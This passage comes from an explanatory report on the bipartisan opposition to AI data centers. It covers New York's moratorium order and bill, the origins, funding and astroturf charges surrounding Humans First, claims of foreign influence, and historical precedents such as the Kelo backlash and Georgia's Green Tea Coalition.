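The two sides disagree most sharply over deportations. Opponents in Tucson told Del Valle that a local project might be for Amazon's cloud computing business, and that Amazon works with ICE. Ocasio-Cortez accused ICE of working with AI companies to watch Americans. Humans First also puts mass surveillance first on its list of risks, so both sides fear it. But a conservative who wants more deportations could see ICE's use of this computing power as a benefit.

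Opponents on both the left and right have voiced the most extreme fear about AI. Kremer has said that AI "could wipe us off the face of the planet". In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by his office, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Ocasio-Cortez described their moratorium as a way to ensure "the safety of humanity". Many residents who worry about noise and wells would not want to go as far as either statement.

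Despite these differences, left and right can cooperate against a single data center. In Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, opponents are fighting a $1.25 billion data center that Los Alamos National Laboratory, which helped develop the first atomic bombs, plans to build on University of Michigan land. Samantha Stewart, a local organizer, told Messersmith-Glavin that people there worry about health, bills, a beloved park, nuclear weapons and becoming a military target. She has met many people with Trump signs in their yards who hate the project. Her own group, which she calls multiracial and "very trans", does not "gel super well" with them, so the two sides work separately but coordinate, which works because they want the same decision from the same officials.

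### A ban, a pause or conditions

Humans First opposes a national moratorium, and Kremer did not support New York's, but the Hernando County protesters The Verge described wanted a permanent ban.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. A county that bans data centers is making its own decision, as Humans First says communities should be able to. Kremer's position on New York is harder to reconcile with this, because the group's campaign page also defends Americans' right to protect "their community and their state". New Yorkers had elected both the legislature that passed a moratorium and the governor who imposed one. Kremer could reply that a statewide pause also binds towns that want a data center. But if enough counties followed Hernando's protesters, the result would resemble the national halt that Humans First rejects.

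A strict enough condition can also work as a ban. The Spring Hill protest ended with a roughly 90-minute presentation on writing zoning rules that keep out very large data centers. Suggestions included allowing them only on several small parcels and requiring a certain amount of reclaimed water.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, chose a pause. She said the state would use the year to write rules protecting the environment and electricity customers (King, 2026, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*). By May, proposed data centers waiting to connect to the state's grid would have needed nearly 12 gigawatts, more than two-thirds of which had joined the queue in 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

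Hochul's Executive Order 62 stops the state's environmental department from processing certain permits for large data centers. Local governments can still issue their own permits, but a project that needs one of the paused state permits has to wait. Hochul said the pause would last a year, but according to DLA Piper, it ends when another agency, the Department of Public Service, finishes a statewide environmental review, so its length may depend on how quickly that agency works.

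The legislature's bill, A11560, would go further than Governor Hochul's executive order. Anna Kelles, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, welcomed the order but listed its gaps in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*. In *New York Governor Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Omits Stronger Climate Provisions*, the consumer group Public Citizen objected that the order omits the bill's clean energy target. The table draws on these two statements and on DLA Piper's comparison.

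| | Executive Order 62 | Bill A11560 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest data center paused | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| Projects that escape the pause | Those whose state applications were already complete | Those already under construction |
| Subjects of the state review | Energy, water, air, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities | A broader list that includes electronic waste, farmland and public health |
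| Electricity costs | Regulators must consider ways to protect other customers | Regulators must create a separate rate class for data centers |
| Benefits for host communities | The state helps local governments negotiate | Certain large data centers must fund local programs |
| Renewable energy | No fixed target | 90% by 2040 |

The rules on electricity costs are meant to keep other customers from paying for equipment built for data centers. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on new lines for a data center and plans to recover the money over 20 years. If the data center closes after five, the utility may spread the unpaid cost over everyone else's bills. New York's regulators will consider making data centers pay part of the cost in advance or contribute to an insurance pool. A separate rate class would also make it easier to charge data centers for the costs they create. A conservative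 worried about bills could support any of these rules, whatever Kremer thinks of the pause.

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want a much broader halt. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop construction of new data centers nationally until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI, however long that takes. The House version would also stop existing data centers from expanding. New York's pause gives officials time to study data centers' effects, while the federal bill would halt construction to put pressure on Congress and the AI industry.

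Other Democrats also support a national moratorium. Bayly Winder, a House candidate, called for one and organized a rally of about 100 people against a 350-megawatt project, according to WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center*.

Kremer's May letter on vetting AI systems shows that she and Sanders both want checks on AI itself, but only Sanders would halt construction to get them.

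Republican officials have mostly proposed conditions on data centers. In June, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a strong supporter of Trump, urged lawmakers to regulate them aggressively. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis backed a bill that would make data centers pay their own utility costs and let counties require them to use reclaimed water. DeSantis also supported large tax breaks for data centers, Del Valle said, citing the Tampa Bay Times.

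Left and right are most likely to agree on the conditions data centers must meet. Organizers of the July protests asked for openness, union jobs and a way to hold developers to their promises. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, said in her office's *Gillibrand Statement On New York State Data Center Moratorium* (2026) that communities needed "ironclad guarantees" on energy bills and water. Humans First asks for "a fair deal" and celebrates "hard caps" on water, noise and pollution. All of them want something stronger than a company's assurance. Residents can do little if a promise like Karlovitch's about water in Kenilworth proves false, but officials can enforce a permit limit backed by meter readings and fines.

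Union jobs would probably be the hardest of these demands for both sides to accept. Hochul's order requires a state agency to help communities negotiate for project labor agreements, in which a developer and unions settle wages and working conditions before construction begins. Republicans have generally opposed government requirements for such agreements.

### Populists or protective neighbors?

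Del Valle explains the agreement by arguing that the real division is between populists and technocrats, with some of each in both parties. A simpler explanation is that people do not want a huge, noisy building near their homes. Critics call this attitude NIMBY, for "not in my backyard".

Someone who objects only to a data center's location may have no complaint about AI and should be satisfied if the developer moves the project far away, but someone who distrusts the companies should still object.

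Northern Virginia offers the best evidence for the simpler explanation. Loudoun County has 233 data centers, which cover more than 3% of its land. In September its board of supervisors voted for a 12-month pause on its own decisions about data centers and electrical substations. In *The Accidental Activists of Data Center Alley*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Quart (2026) found that the local opponents came from both parties and that most had joined to protect their own homes and exclusive private communities. Some refused to criticize AI at all, and called popular fears of data centers "overblown". Quart sees data centers as a sign of the power of "tech oligarchs", so she had no obvious reason to play down the opponents' hostility to the industry.

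Jessica Medeiros, a Virginia activist, has a data center four city blocks long at the end of her street. It runs on gas turbines instead of the public grid, and she showed Quart where the soot usually falls. She can object to this without a theory of elites. Elena Schlossberg, another Virginia activist, told Fortune (2025) that the dispute had "never been red versus blue" and that it set residents against people who wanted to industrialize the area.

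But people also organize where no developer has announced a project, and location cannot explain that. In Seattle, climate activists and democratic socialists held panel discussions about data centers in the fall of 2025, months before plans for at least five in the city became public. Engelfried reports that they first intended to help communities elsewhere in the state. Cardona's worry in Tyler was also about AI in general. In Michigan, Nathan Kim of the university's graduate employees' union said that data centers had become an outlet for "built-up resentment and hatred of Big Tech".

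The Spring Hill protesters fit both explanations. They knew that Florida already had about a hundred smaller data centers and did not mind them. But one woman told Del Valle that ChatGPT had advised a friend of hers to end their friendship, and others saw the companies as outsiders changing a community that had already changed too much. If populism means hostility to everyone powerful, the protesters were only partly populist. Del Valle found that they blamed technology billionaires, the governor and county commissioners, but rarely Trump, who supports the same companies.

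The simpler explanation probably applies to more Republicans than Democrats, given how many Republicans in the polls accepted data centers elsewhere. Neither explanation applies to everyone, and a person can hold both objections.

Del Valle thought residents wanted a say in how companies build even more than they wanted the data centers gone. If so, an open process might satisfy some of the people who now demand a ban. It would do less for Medeiros, whose data center is already running.

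### Does fighting buildings leave AI companies' power untouched?

In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that opponents may be focusing on too small a problem. They think the companies want to capture the value of whole industries, from software to legal services, and would rather debate construction than that goal.

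They argue that AI companies can withstand losing many local fights. Opponents tend to defeat speculative projects early, including some that developers might never have built, while well-funded projects often survive. In Saline Township, Michigan, officials rejected a data center for OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the township of 3,000 people and won a settlement that let them build. Demand for giant data centers may also fall if smaller AI models can run on people's phones and computers. Opponents would then have spent years fighting a temporary boom while the companies kept their wealth and political influence.

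Schneier and Sanders would tax AI computing, regulate how companies use AI, limit corporate money in elections and develop publicly controlled AI. Conservatives who distrust technology billionaires might accept some of this, but many of them would find it hard to support a new tax and a public competitor to private AI companies.

A reader, "cls," replied under the essay that people already understood the concentration of wealth and power, and that most of the people this reader had talked to saw limiting data centers as "the only knob we have". Del Valle similarly said that council meetings give people a feeling of control. Residents cannot vote on how a chatbot behaves or how a social network targets advertisements, but they can ask a county board to refuse a permit. Weinstein (2026), in *Why data centers are such a potent symbol*, adds that data centers are physical, unlike most technology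 infrastructure, which people barely see.

This reply explains why people target data centers, and it is strongest for those whose main concern is the building itself. If Hernando County keeps out a data center, its residents protect their groundwater even if the company becomes no weaker. Local refusals do much less to limit the companies' power, because a developer can take the project to another county. To gain influence over the industry, opponents would need to block construction across a large area for a long time. The federal moratorium would do that, but Humans First and Kremer reject it, so the left and right share a target but disagree on the measure that could give them the most power.

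Schneier and Sanders call opposition to data centers "just a starting point", and they do not ask people to stop protesting. Stewart's hopes in Michigan are compatible with this. She wants to build enough trust among her neighbors that they will be ready for "the next thing we need to fight".

### How long the issue could stay bipartisan

In June, experts told Grist that it was too early to know whether the opposition would outlast normal party politics. Megan Mullin, a professor of public policy at the University of California, Los Angeles, said that once an issue attracts broad political attention, "the forces of partisanship tend to overwhelm everything else". She expected politicians to try to use the issue before the midterms.

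Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch had seen this happen with fracking, which forces water into underground rock to release natural gas. He said that many Republicans were angry about it at first, and that opponents complained about water, noise and heavy industry in rural places, much as data center opponents do now. After New York banned fracking in 2014, Beauchamp expected other states to follow. But fossil fuel lobbyists and Republican officials presented the opposition as an environmentalist attack on energy and working people. By June 2026, only five states had bans.

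Some conservatives have since described the data center opposition in similar terms. City Journal, the conservative Manhattan Institute's magazine, emphasized the socialist, antiwar and anti-ICE groups involved. In late August, the Washington Examiner's *What the data center backlash has in common with 'Free Palestine'* (2026) traced the movement to "leftist activists". Moratoriums could become a partisan issue sooner than water or secrecy, because their most prominent sponsors are Democrats. The day after Hochul's order, Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) suggested that other Democratic governors might copy it.

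Fracking may be an imperfect guide, though. It paid royalties to many rural landowners and employed people in places that voted Republican, so the party had local supporters to defend. A data center can bring a county a lot of tax revenue, but it pays few residents directly. Evan Sutton, a communications consultant who has helped connect data center opponents around the country, was more hopeful than Mullin or Beauchamp. He told Grist that the issue offered "a remarkable and probably very rare opportunity" to build alliances across parties.

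## Was the campaign grassroots, and who was behind it?

Humans First calls itself a grassroots movement, but staff of a San Francisco nonprofit set it up in January 2026 to build public support for regulating AI, and it took up data centers later. The residents in Kenilworth, by contrast, already had their own campaign. Critics who called the protest campaign fake often treated evidence about the national group as evidence about the rallies, or vice versa.

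### How Humans First began

The idea came partly from Joe Allen, who covered technology for *War Room*, the podcast of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Allen opposes transhumanism, the belief that technology can free people from human limits. According to Transformer, he was summing up his views as "Humans First" by May 2025, and around then he began thinking about a movement of MAGA conservatives and disaffected liberals. That year he met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that researches the dangers of AI and has a lobbying arm. Allen says they started discussing the new group that summer. He did not share the fear that AI would ruin humanity, but he thought the warnings were compelling enough to build a movement on.

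In January 2026, Zhang and a CAIS colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the organization that became Humans First. CAIS staff had asked other AI safety advocates who could lead the organization's conservative half. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who now heads the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended Kremer. Reuters calls her a co-founder, but by this account she was an early recruit.

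The group launched publicly in March as a "nonpartisan social movement." Kremer directed its conservative coalition, and Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer, directed its left-wing one. The group held nine town halls that month, before its tour ended. In Florida, it backed a bill from Governor DeSantis that would require a parent's permission for children to have accounts with companion chatbots. At a church in Manhattan, according to Spitfire News, organizers promoted a pledge for politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir, and from their largest investors. People at the meeting talked about AI in general, from lost entry-level jobs to mass surveillance.

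### From two coalitions to one

A month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First announced that it was now an organization of "grassroots conservatives" led by Kremer. It still promised to put the future of AI "in the hands of everyday people", but changed its description of itself from "nonpartisan social movement" to "conservative social movement".

In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said the original plan was good in theory but "just wasn't going to work", because left and right use different language and organize differently. Transformer suggests that pressure from prominent supporters of the AI industry also contributed. They had been accusing Humans First of being a front for liberal donors, and some of them had influence with Trump, who distrusts groups that are friendly with Democrats. The timing fits, since the accusations appeared in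 March and the change came in April. The two explanations are also compatible, because a group seen as a liberal front would struggle to win conservatives' trust.

Kremer addressed conservatives in these terms before the change. In an April 8 opinion article for *The Washington Times*, Kremer (2026) praised MAGA for proving that change starts with the people, and said it was time to tell "Big AI billionaires" that "our values and movement are not for sale".

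In August, after the split had been announced, the left coalition was still becoming an independent organization. McCoy had left after helping with the move, and Allen left because he wanted the group to stay nonpartisan. Kremer's side hired six advisers and staff members, including Sarah Makin, a senior adviser in the first Trump administration, and Ken Mayo, who directed field operations for Trump's campaign in the Florida primary. *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* (Talcott, 2026) reported that the Republican Party lists Kremer as a Georgia member of the Republican National Committee, its governing body.

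### Who pays for Humans First

The only funder on record is CAIS, which gave Humans First a start-up loan that the group was to repay from donations. Kremer told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the loan, and she declined to say how much it was. Humans First did not answer a question about other funders.

CAIS has received much of its own money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour and funds a lot of work on the dangers of AI. Between November 2022 and early 2024, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in the movement, gave CAIS more than $10.5 million. The grantmaker is now called Coefficient Giving, and its main backer is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

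Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not donated to CAIS for several years and that Humans First was already independent when she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she said. That may be true of direct donations, but if CAIS made the loan from general funds that included Coefficient's grants, some of Moskovitz's money indirectly helped start Humans First. This could have happened without Moskovitz knowing about the group, and no published evidence shows that he or Coefficient asked CAIS to create it. Kremer's claim that Humans First was independent is less convincing. It was a separate legal entity, but two CAIS employees had founded it, CAIS staff had looked for its conservative leader, and it still owed CAIS money in August.

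It may eventually be possible to answer some of these questions from tax records. By March, Humans First had applied to become a 501(c)(3), the usual legal status for an American charity. These charities file annual returns that anyone can read. The returns show total donations and debts but usually not donors' names. A return for 2026 would not be due until 2027.

### The charge that effective altruists built it to win over the right

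Jordan Schachtel, who publishes the newsletter The Dossier, made the most detailed accusation. In his March article, "Built to Deceive", he argued that effective altruists had created Humans First to promote AI regulation to conservatives who would not trust it coming from progressives. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, which appears to be a revised version of the article, makes the same case and mentions the April rebrand.

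Schachtel was right that CAIS employees incorporated the group and that CAIS had received millions from Moskovitz's grantmaker. He also reported that the group's website did not name these founders, and that its Instagram account had originally featured almost only staff from organizations close to effective altruism.

Schachtel also points to Allen's contact with the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety nonprofit. Its co-founder Max Tegmark invited Allen to a private meeting in Manhattan, then to a conference in New Orleans in January 2026, where about 90 political and civic leaders worked on a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it, as did the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of labor unions. This is weak evidence of a covert operation, because the institute announced the declaration itself, in a press release in which Hardin (2026)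 called the mix of faith groups, conservative media figures, unions and progressive groups "extraordinary". Allen also says he was already discussing Humans First with CAIS the previous summer.

Schachtel mainly concludes that Humans First is a "censorship vehicle" through which the left would control what AI systems may say. He infers this from the founders' associations and offers no internal document or policy proposal in which Humans First asks for such control. The letter Kremer led in May was about examining powerful AI models before their release. Schachtel also has an interest in the dispute, since Transformer identifies him as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns for the AI industry. This is a reason to be careful with his account of the founders' motives, though it does not affect the incorporation records.

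Elon Musk and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, praised Schachtel's March article. In July, the venture capitalist and Trump donor Marc Andreessen shared a thread that cited the article and called Humans First a socialist group opposed to ICE.

On July 17, the day before the protests, The New Republic replied that Schachtel had described "coalition-building, not deceit". It said a small group of effective altruists created Humans First to involve conservatives in the fight against data centers, then handed it over to the conservatives. The handover did take place, but the group's original purpose was broader. Humans First began with AI safety and had a left coalition as well as a right one. A group can also build a coalition while deceiving people about who is paying for it. The reply would be stronger if Humans First had named CAIS on its website from the beginning, though an organizer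 did tell Tenbarge about CAIS when she asked in March.

Kremer replied that she had not known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier, and that some of her team probably still did not know. This is a good answer to an accusation that she secretly shares the movement's beliefs, but not to the Washington Examiner's question about whether she might be its "unwitting" conservative face, because someone in that position would not know either. Her record is a better answer to that question. She has spent years organizing conservatives against elites, and she says her concern about AI came from stories of chatbots manipulating children and helping people take their own lives.

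### The charge of a hidden left-wing network

In June, Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, noticed that the Humans First privacy policy mentioned Action Network. Action Network is software that activists use to organize events and raise money, and its makers market it as a tool for building "progressive" power. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?*, published in the conservative Daily Wire, argued that no genuinely conservative group would choose the software or be allowed to use it.

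A simpler explanation is that Humans First picked the software when half of the group was a left coalition, and never replaced it. Humans First has not confirmed this, but it fits the dates. Berrien wrongly describes "nonpartisan" as a retreat from "America First". Humans First used "nonpartisan" in March, before it began using "America First" in April. The article includes two left-wing organizers, one from the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and one who had worked to turn out voters for Kamala Harris. They are evidence of what the group was like before it changed.

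The broader accusation came after the protests, in a July 23 article for the conservative site Townhall, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*. In it, Curtis (2026) called the group's conservative label "a lie" and wrote that Green Party figures and activists close to the Democratic Party were behind the group.

Curtis relied on a review by Fox News Digital, which found the CAIS employees in the incorporation records. The review also found that the Humans First website listed a chapter of the Illinois Green Party among the organizers of a protest near Chicago. Alexandria Keating-Sofiakis, a congressional candidate affiliated with the same party, organized a protest about 50 miles northwest of the city. In Gilroy, California, protesters held anti-ICE signs.

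These examples show that people on the left hosted or attended some of the rallies, but not that they were running Humans First. The group had invited local organizations to sign up, so a Green Party chapter could host a rally without any influence over the group's national policy. The chapter's involvement was public, since its name was on the website. Curtis opens her article by promoting the Innovation Council, which campaigns for Trump's AI policy, and she reproduces its posts.

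In Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), Humans First spokesman Chris Barron replied that winning over people who had not been Republicans was one of the "foundational building blocks" of MAGA. He added, "we've been loyal supporters of the president from the very beginning". That is true of Kremer and Barron, who was a media surrogate for Trump's 2016 campaign, but it is misleading about an organization that started with a left coalition. The article also quotes an unnamed source who said nobody in Humans First had access to the White House or influence there. This suggests that Trump's staff do not accept the group as an ally, but a group can be conservative without the president's approval.

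Some critics on the right have attacked Kremer for nearly the opposite reason. Nathan Leamer helps lead the advocacy arm of a political committee backed by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He compared her to a leader of the storming of the Bastille. His objection is to a conservative radical, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that her conservatism is fake.

### The charge that Republicans were steering leftists

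Tenbarge had the opposite suspicion in March. More than 50 people came to the Manhattan town hall. The audience seemed to lean left, and some wore merchandise supporting the city's socialist mayor, Zohran Mamdani. All three organizers who spoke had left-wing backgrounds. Allen, a Trump voter, sat in a back corner and did not speak. In July, Tenbarge described this in Spitfire News as Republicans "quietly" orchestrating the group.

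Her March report supports a weaker version of this. Conservatives held important positions in Humans First, and someone who saw only the speakers would not have known it. But McCoy directed the left coalition, and CAIS employees, not Republicans, had incorporated the group. Tenbarge also wrote that Humans First was not trying to hide its MAGA members, who appeared throughout its social media accounts. The conversion to a conservative group in April made her suspicion look more reasonable, but it showed only that Kremer's side had won by then, not that it was already in charge in March.

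In the same month, Schachtel accused the left of hiding behind conservatives, while Tenbarge made the opposite accusation. The group included both left and right, and each writer focused on the half that the other's audience was less likely to notice.

Tenbarge also worried about what the coalition would achieve, a concern that does not depend on anyone having a secret plan. For instance, Democrats might provide the votes for a child safety law, and Republican officials would then decide how to enforce it. She thought some of the laws the organizers supported would require adults to upload identification, which would increase the surveillance that nearly everyone at the meeting feared.

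Tenbarge also mentioned an older theory that groups like CAIS exaggerate the risk of extinction to help the largest AI companies get the rules they want. CAIS has disputed this. The pledge not to take money from those companies makes the theory harder to apply to Humans First, and Tenbarge did not conclude that AI companies had fooled the audience.

### Foreign money

The claims about foreign money mostly concern opposition to data centers in general. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said at an event in May, "It's not organic and local, some of this is foreign-sourced dark money." His department did not respond to detailed questions about the claim, according to Reader Supported News' *Amid Data Center Protests*.

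Kevin O'Leary, the television investor behind the 40,000-acre project in Box Elder County, Utah, was more specific. He said his team had examined internet addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government. He identified them as the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and Elevate Strategies, a consulting firm for Democratic candidates. Both denied it. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR report published by Michigan Public, found that the nonprofit's revenue was about $200,000 in 2024, similar to the previous decade. Those records predate the fight over O'Leary's project, so they cannot rule out a payment in 2026. But it was up to O'Leary to support his accusation, and he did not respond when NPR asked him about it.

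The best evidence of Chinese involvement comes from OpenAI. In June, it announced that it had banned a group of accounts, probably run by a Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The operators had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centers while pretending to be Americans. The posts attracted little attention, and OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said that "the debate existed already". OpenAI's conclusion that the operation had little effect is more credible because the company needs data centers and would benefit if people believed that China was behind the opposition.

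Groups that support the AI industry say they have seen a barrage of foreign posts, but in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), they admitted that they could not say how many came from China or its proxies. Their examples include "Indiana Life", a Facebook page with 44,000 followers that is run from Bangladesh and repeatedly warns that data centers will harm the state. This is deceptive, but it is not evidence of Chinese control. The people running the page might simply be trying to make money from an unpopular subject. Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR, "We haven't found much." He could not rule out secret payments, but thought China had no need to make them when so many Americans were already angry.

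Other accusations are about large donors and established organizations. The American Energy Institute claimed that groups opposing data centers had received over $39 million from foreign billionaires, according to The Daily Wire's *Left-Wing Foreign Billionaires Fund Groups Trying To Cripple AI Infrastructure*. Environmental groups usually work on many issues, so they may not have spent all of that money on data center protests. Power the Future, which supports the energy industry, blames the Sierra Club and Earthjustice, and says Earthjustice has filed lawsuits against data centers in eight states. Both are national organizations with professional staff, so "grassroots" describes them poorly, though they sue under their own names.

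Some of the accusers disclose little about their own funding. CASE, a free-market lobbying group, does not reveal most of its funders. Fox News used a CASE report as the basis for a story linking the No Kings protests to the fight against data centers, but 404 Media examined the report and found no mention of No Kings. Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media, found that Fox News kept repeating the claim about secret money while other right-wing commentators disagreed.

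None of this evidence connects foreign money to Humans First or to the July 18 rallies.

### The Democratic Socialists of America

Organized socialists are openly involved in the opposition. City Journal, which is hostile to them, reported on an online event that the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA) held on June 21. Astra Taylor, a DSA member, called the issue "one of the biggest political opportunities that I've personally ever seen" and said that data centers give communities a physical place to organize and "push back on the billionaire agenda". Kristen Gonzalez, a New York state senator, also spoke about the legislature's moratorium bill.

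Local DSA chapters want different things. The Seattle chapter has called for a statewide moratorium on AI development. The Washington, D.C., chapter blames data centers for higher utility bills and wants communities to control the electricity system. Members in Arizona are campaigning for a public takeover of Tucson Electric Power. In Ithaca, New York, where DSA has won seats on the city council, members oppose a project by the company TeraWulf and have promised to "electorally punish" officials who helped it.

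City Journal argues that the issue helps left-wing groups recruit ordinary Americans. Taylor's talk of a political opportunity supports this, though a socialist would probably see nothing wrong with such recruiting. Political groups normally try to recruit people who are already angry about something. Kremer does the same when she invites conservatives worried about a local data center to join a campaign for stricter AI rules.

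But recruiting from an opposition movement is different from creating it. City Journal's own history begins with local environmental groups and historic preservationists in Virginia, and says the national left became involved later. In describing the successes of Honor the Earth, the Indigenous group, the magazine also cites Data Center Watch's national total for blocked and delayed projects, which doesn't measure what one group achieved. No published evidence shows DSA funding or directing Humans First.

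### A test for astroturf

To identify an astroturf campaign, it helps to ask who pays, who decides, and whether local groups existed before the sponsor arrived. The answers for Humans First differ from those for the rallies.

| Question | Humans First | Local rallies |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | CAIS, through a loan of unknown size; other funders unknown | Local donors help in Kenilworth; little information elsewhere |
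| Who decides? | Kremer has been chair since April; any continuing role for CAIS is unknown | Humans First chose the date; local hosts ran at least some of the rallies |
| Did local groups exist first? | No, CAIS employees founded it | Yes in Kenilworth, apparently not in Tyler, unknown in most places |

Professional advocates planned Humans First, incorporated it, borrowed money for it and then looked for people who could attract members. The group calls itself "grassroots", which can fairly describe the people it wants to organize, but not its own origins. Critics can also legitimately complain that it refuses to reveal the size of the loan or name other funders, especially since it condemns technology companies for secrecy.

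Calling the campaign "astroturf" goes too far in the other direction, at least on the present evidence. Nobody has shown that CAIS has controlled Kremer's decisions since April. Jason Hausenloy, its policy lead, said in a personal capacity that the two groups' missions were aligned, but groups can have aligned missions without one controlling the other. Board minutes or the loan terms would be much better evidence of control. If the loan allowed CAIS to approve staff or policies, for example, Schachtel's case would be considerably stronger.

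Hundreds of local groups were already opposing data centers around the time Zhang and Agarwal filed their papers, so Humans First could not have created them. Humans First took up the issue after these groups had made it popular, and used their anger to build support for its wider campaign on AI.

The best evidence about an individual rally comes from Kenilworth. The residents' coalition there had its own dispute with the council, and Toni, who lives beside the construction site, offered to match up to $1,500 in donations to the coalition. Transformer found no record of Humans First paying for the Facebook advertisement that brought the rally's organizer to the national campaign. Wilkes rejected the astroturf charge and had never heard of Humans First, but people at the rally would not have heard of a well-hidden sponsor, so the protests in May are better evidence.

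One way to judge the other rallies is to ask whether they would have happened without Humans First. People in Kenilworth would still have been fighting CoreWeave in July, but Cardona's rally in Tyler probably would not have taken place, though her worry about AI was as sincere as theirs.

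## Have left and right joined against building projects before?

Left and right have joined against building projects several times in the past 20 years. They opposed the forced sale of homes in Connecticut, an oil pipeline in Nebraska, and carbon dioxide pipelines in Iowa and South Dakota. In Georgia they campaigned together against an electricity monopoly. These alliances changed laws and helped to stop some projects, but there is little sign that they led many voters to switch parties.

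### The backlash against Kelo in 2005

In 2000 the city of New London, Connecticut, adopted a plan to redevelop a waterfront neighborhood beside a new Pfizer research center. The city let a private nonprofit corporation use eminent domain against owners who refused to sell. The corporation tried to take ten homes, including Susette Kelo's small pink house, and five other properties so that private developers could build there. The city argued that the development would bring jobs and tax revenue. In June 2005 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the city in *Kelo v. City of New London*.

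A week later the House of Representatives voted 365 to 33 to denounce the ruling. *The Limits of Backlash* (Somin, 2007) lists critics from the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh to the left-wing consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Limbaugh complained that government could now take homes from "the little guy" for a big developer. Representative Maxine Waters, a California Democrat, called the ruling "the most un-American thing that can be done". In one national survey, 85% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats disagreed with the ruling, a gap half the size of the one Gallup found over data centers.

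Conservatives spoke mainly of property rights and limits on government, but the Kelo case also involved unequal political power. In *Arguing Kelo Then and Now*, Kelo's lawyers, Bullock and Berliner (2025), describe how a private club popular with Connecticut politicians escaped demolition. The club's leaders got a meeting with the developers and a Pfizer executive, but none of the homeowners who sued did.

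The political victory was limited. Writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy ten years after the ruling, Somin counted 45 states that had passed eminent domain laws in response. Bullock and Berliner put the number at 47 by 2025. Somin judged that more than half of the laws he counted did not really restrict such takings. Many still let cities take "blighted" property and defined blight very broadly. Somin had filed a brief on the owners' side and wanted judges to limit takings, so he had a reason to emphasize the laws' weakness, but readers can check his classification against their wording.

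Somin argued that voters had heard about the ruling but had little reason to study the bills, so legislators could satisfy them with symbolic ones. As evidence, he pointed out that laws passed by referendum were usually stronger, especially when citizens had written them. Similarly, a legislature could win praise for a data center law on secrecy or water that leaves most projects untouched.

The critics of Kelo never formed a lasting organization, and most of the new laws passed within three years. The owners lost their land. New London never found a developer for the whole site and spent about two decades selling it in pieces, at a discount and with large tax breaks.

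### Georgia's Green Tea Coalition in 2013

The Green Tea Coalition is the closest precedent for Kremer's campaign, because it also came out of the Georgia Tea Party and involved electricity bills. Debbie Dooley, a co-founder of the Atlanta Tea Party, worked with the Sierra Club to make the utility Georgia Power buy more solar energy. The coalition also included activists from the NAACP and Occupy Atlanta, according to Truthout's *Launch of Green Tea Coalition Drives a Wedge Through Georgia's Tea Party*.

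Dooley made a free-market argument for solar power, writing in Grist that "giant utility monopolies deserve at least some competition". At a rally outside the state capitol, she said that "a monopoly is slavery" and "it is not freedom and liberty", according to WABE's *Green Tea Coalition Rallies for More Solar, Vogtle Cost Controls*. She was also angry about a monthly fee that customers were paying toward new nuclear reactors at Plant Vogtle. So Georgia conservatives had already used "liberty" against a private company, and objected to paying for its construction projects, 13 years before the data center protests.

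Some conservatives opposed Dooley. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group founded with money from the Koch brothers, campaigned against the solar plan. Its dispute with her resembles the one between Kremer and conservatives who see data centers as ordinary private development.

In July 2013 Georgia's utility regulators, all Republicans, approved the solar plan 3 to 2. Only about 50 supporters came to the coalition's formal launch the next month, according to WABE's *Green Tea Coalition Aims to Bridge Partisan Divide*. A small group can evidently win when it needs to persuade only three officials, though the regulators may have had other reasons. Atlanta Progressive News' *Environmentalists, Tea Party Patriots Win Solar Expansion at PSC* (2013) noted that Georgia Power kept its monopoly. In 2015 a state law made it easier for homeowners to finance rooftop panels through other companies.

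Dooley did not expect a wider alliance. "We agree on the need to develop clean energy, but not much else," she said in an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Green Tea Coalition Merges Tea Party Politics And Environmentalism*. *Why This Tea Party Leader Is Seeing Green on Solar Energy* (Toomey, 2015) reported that by 2015 she had taken the campaign to Florida, where she promoted a ballot initiative to let homeowners sell their solar power. The initiative failed to qualify for the 2016 ballot. The coalition worked on a few energy questions and faded without becoming a broader movement.

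### Pipelines in Nebraska, Iowa and South Dakota

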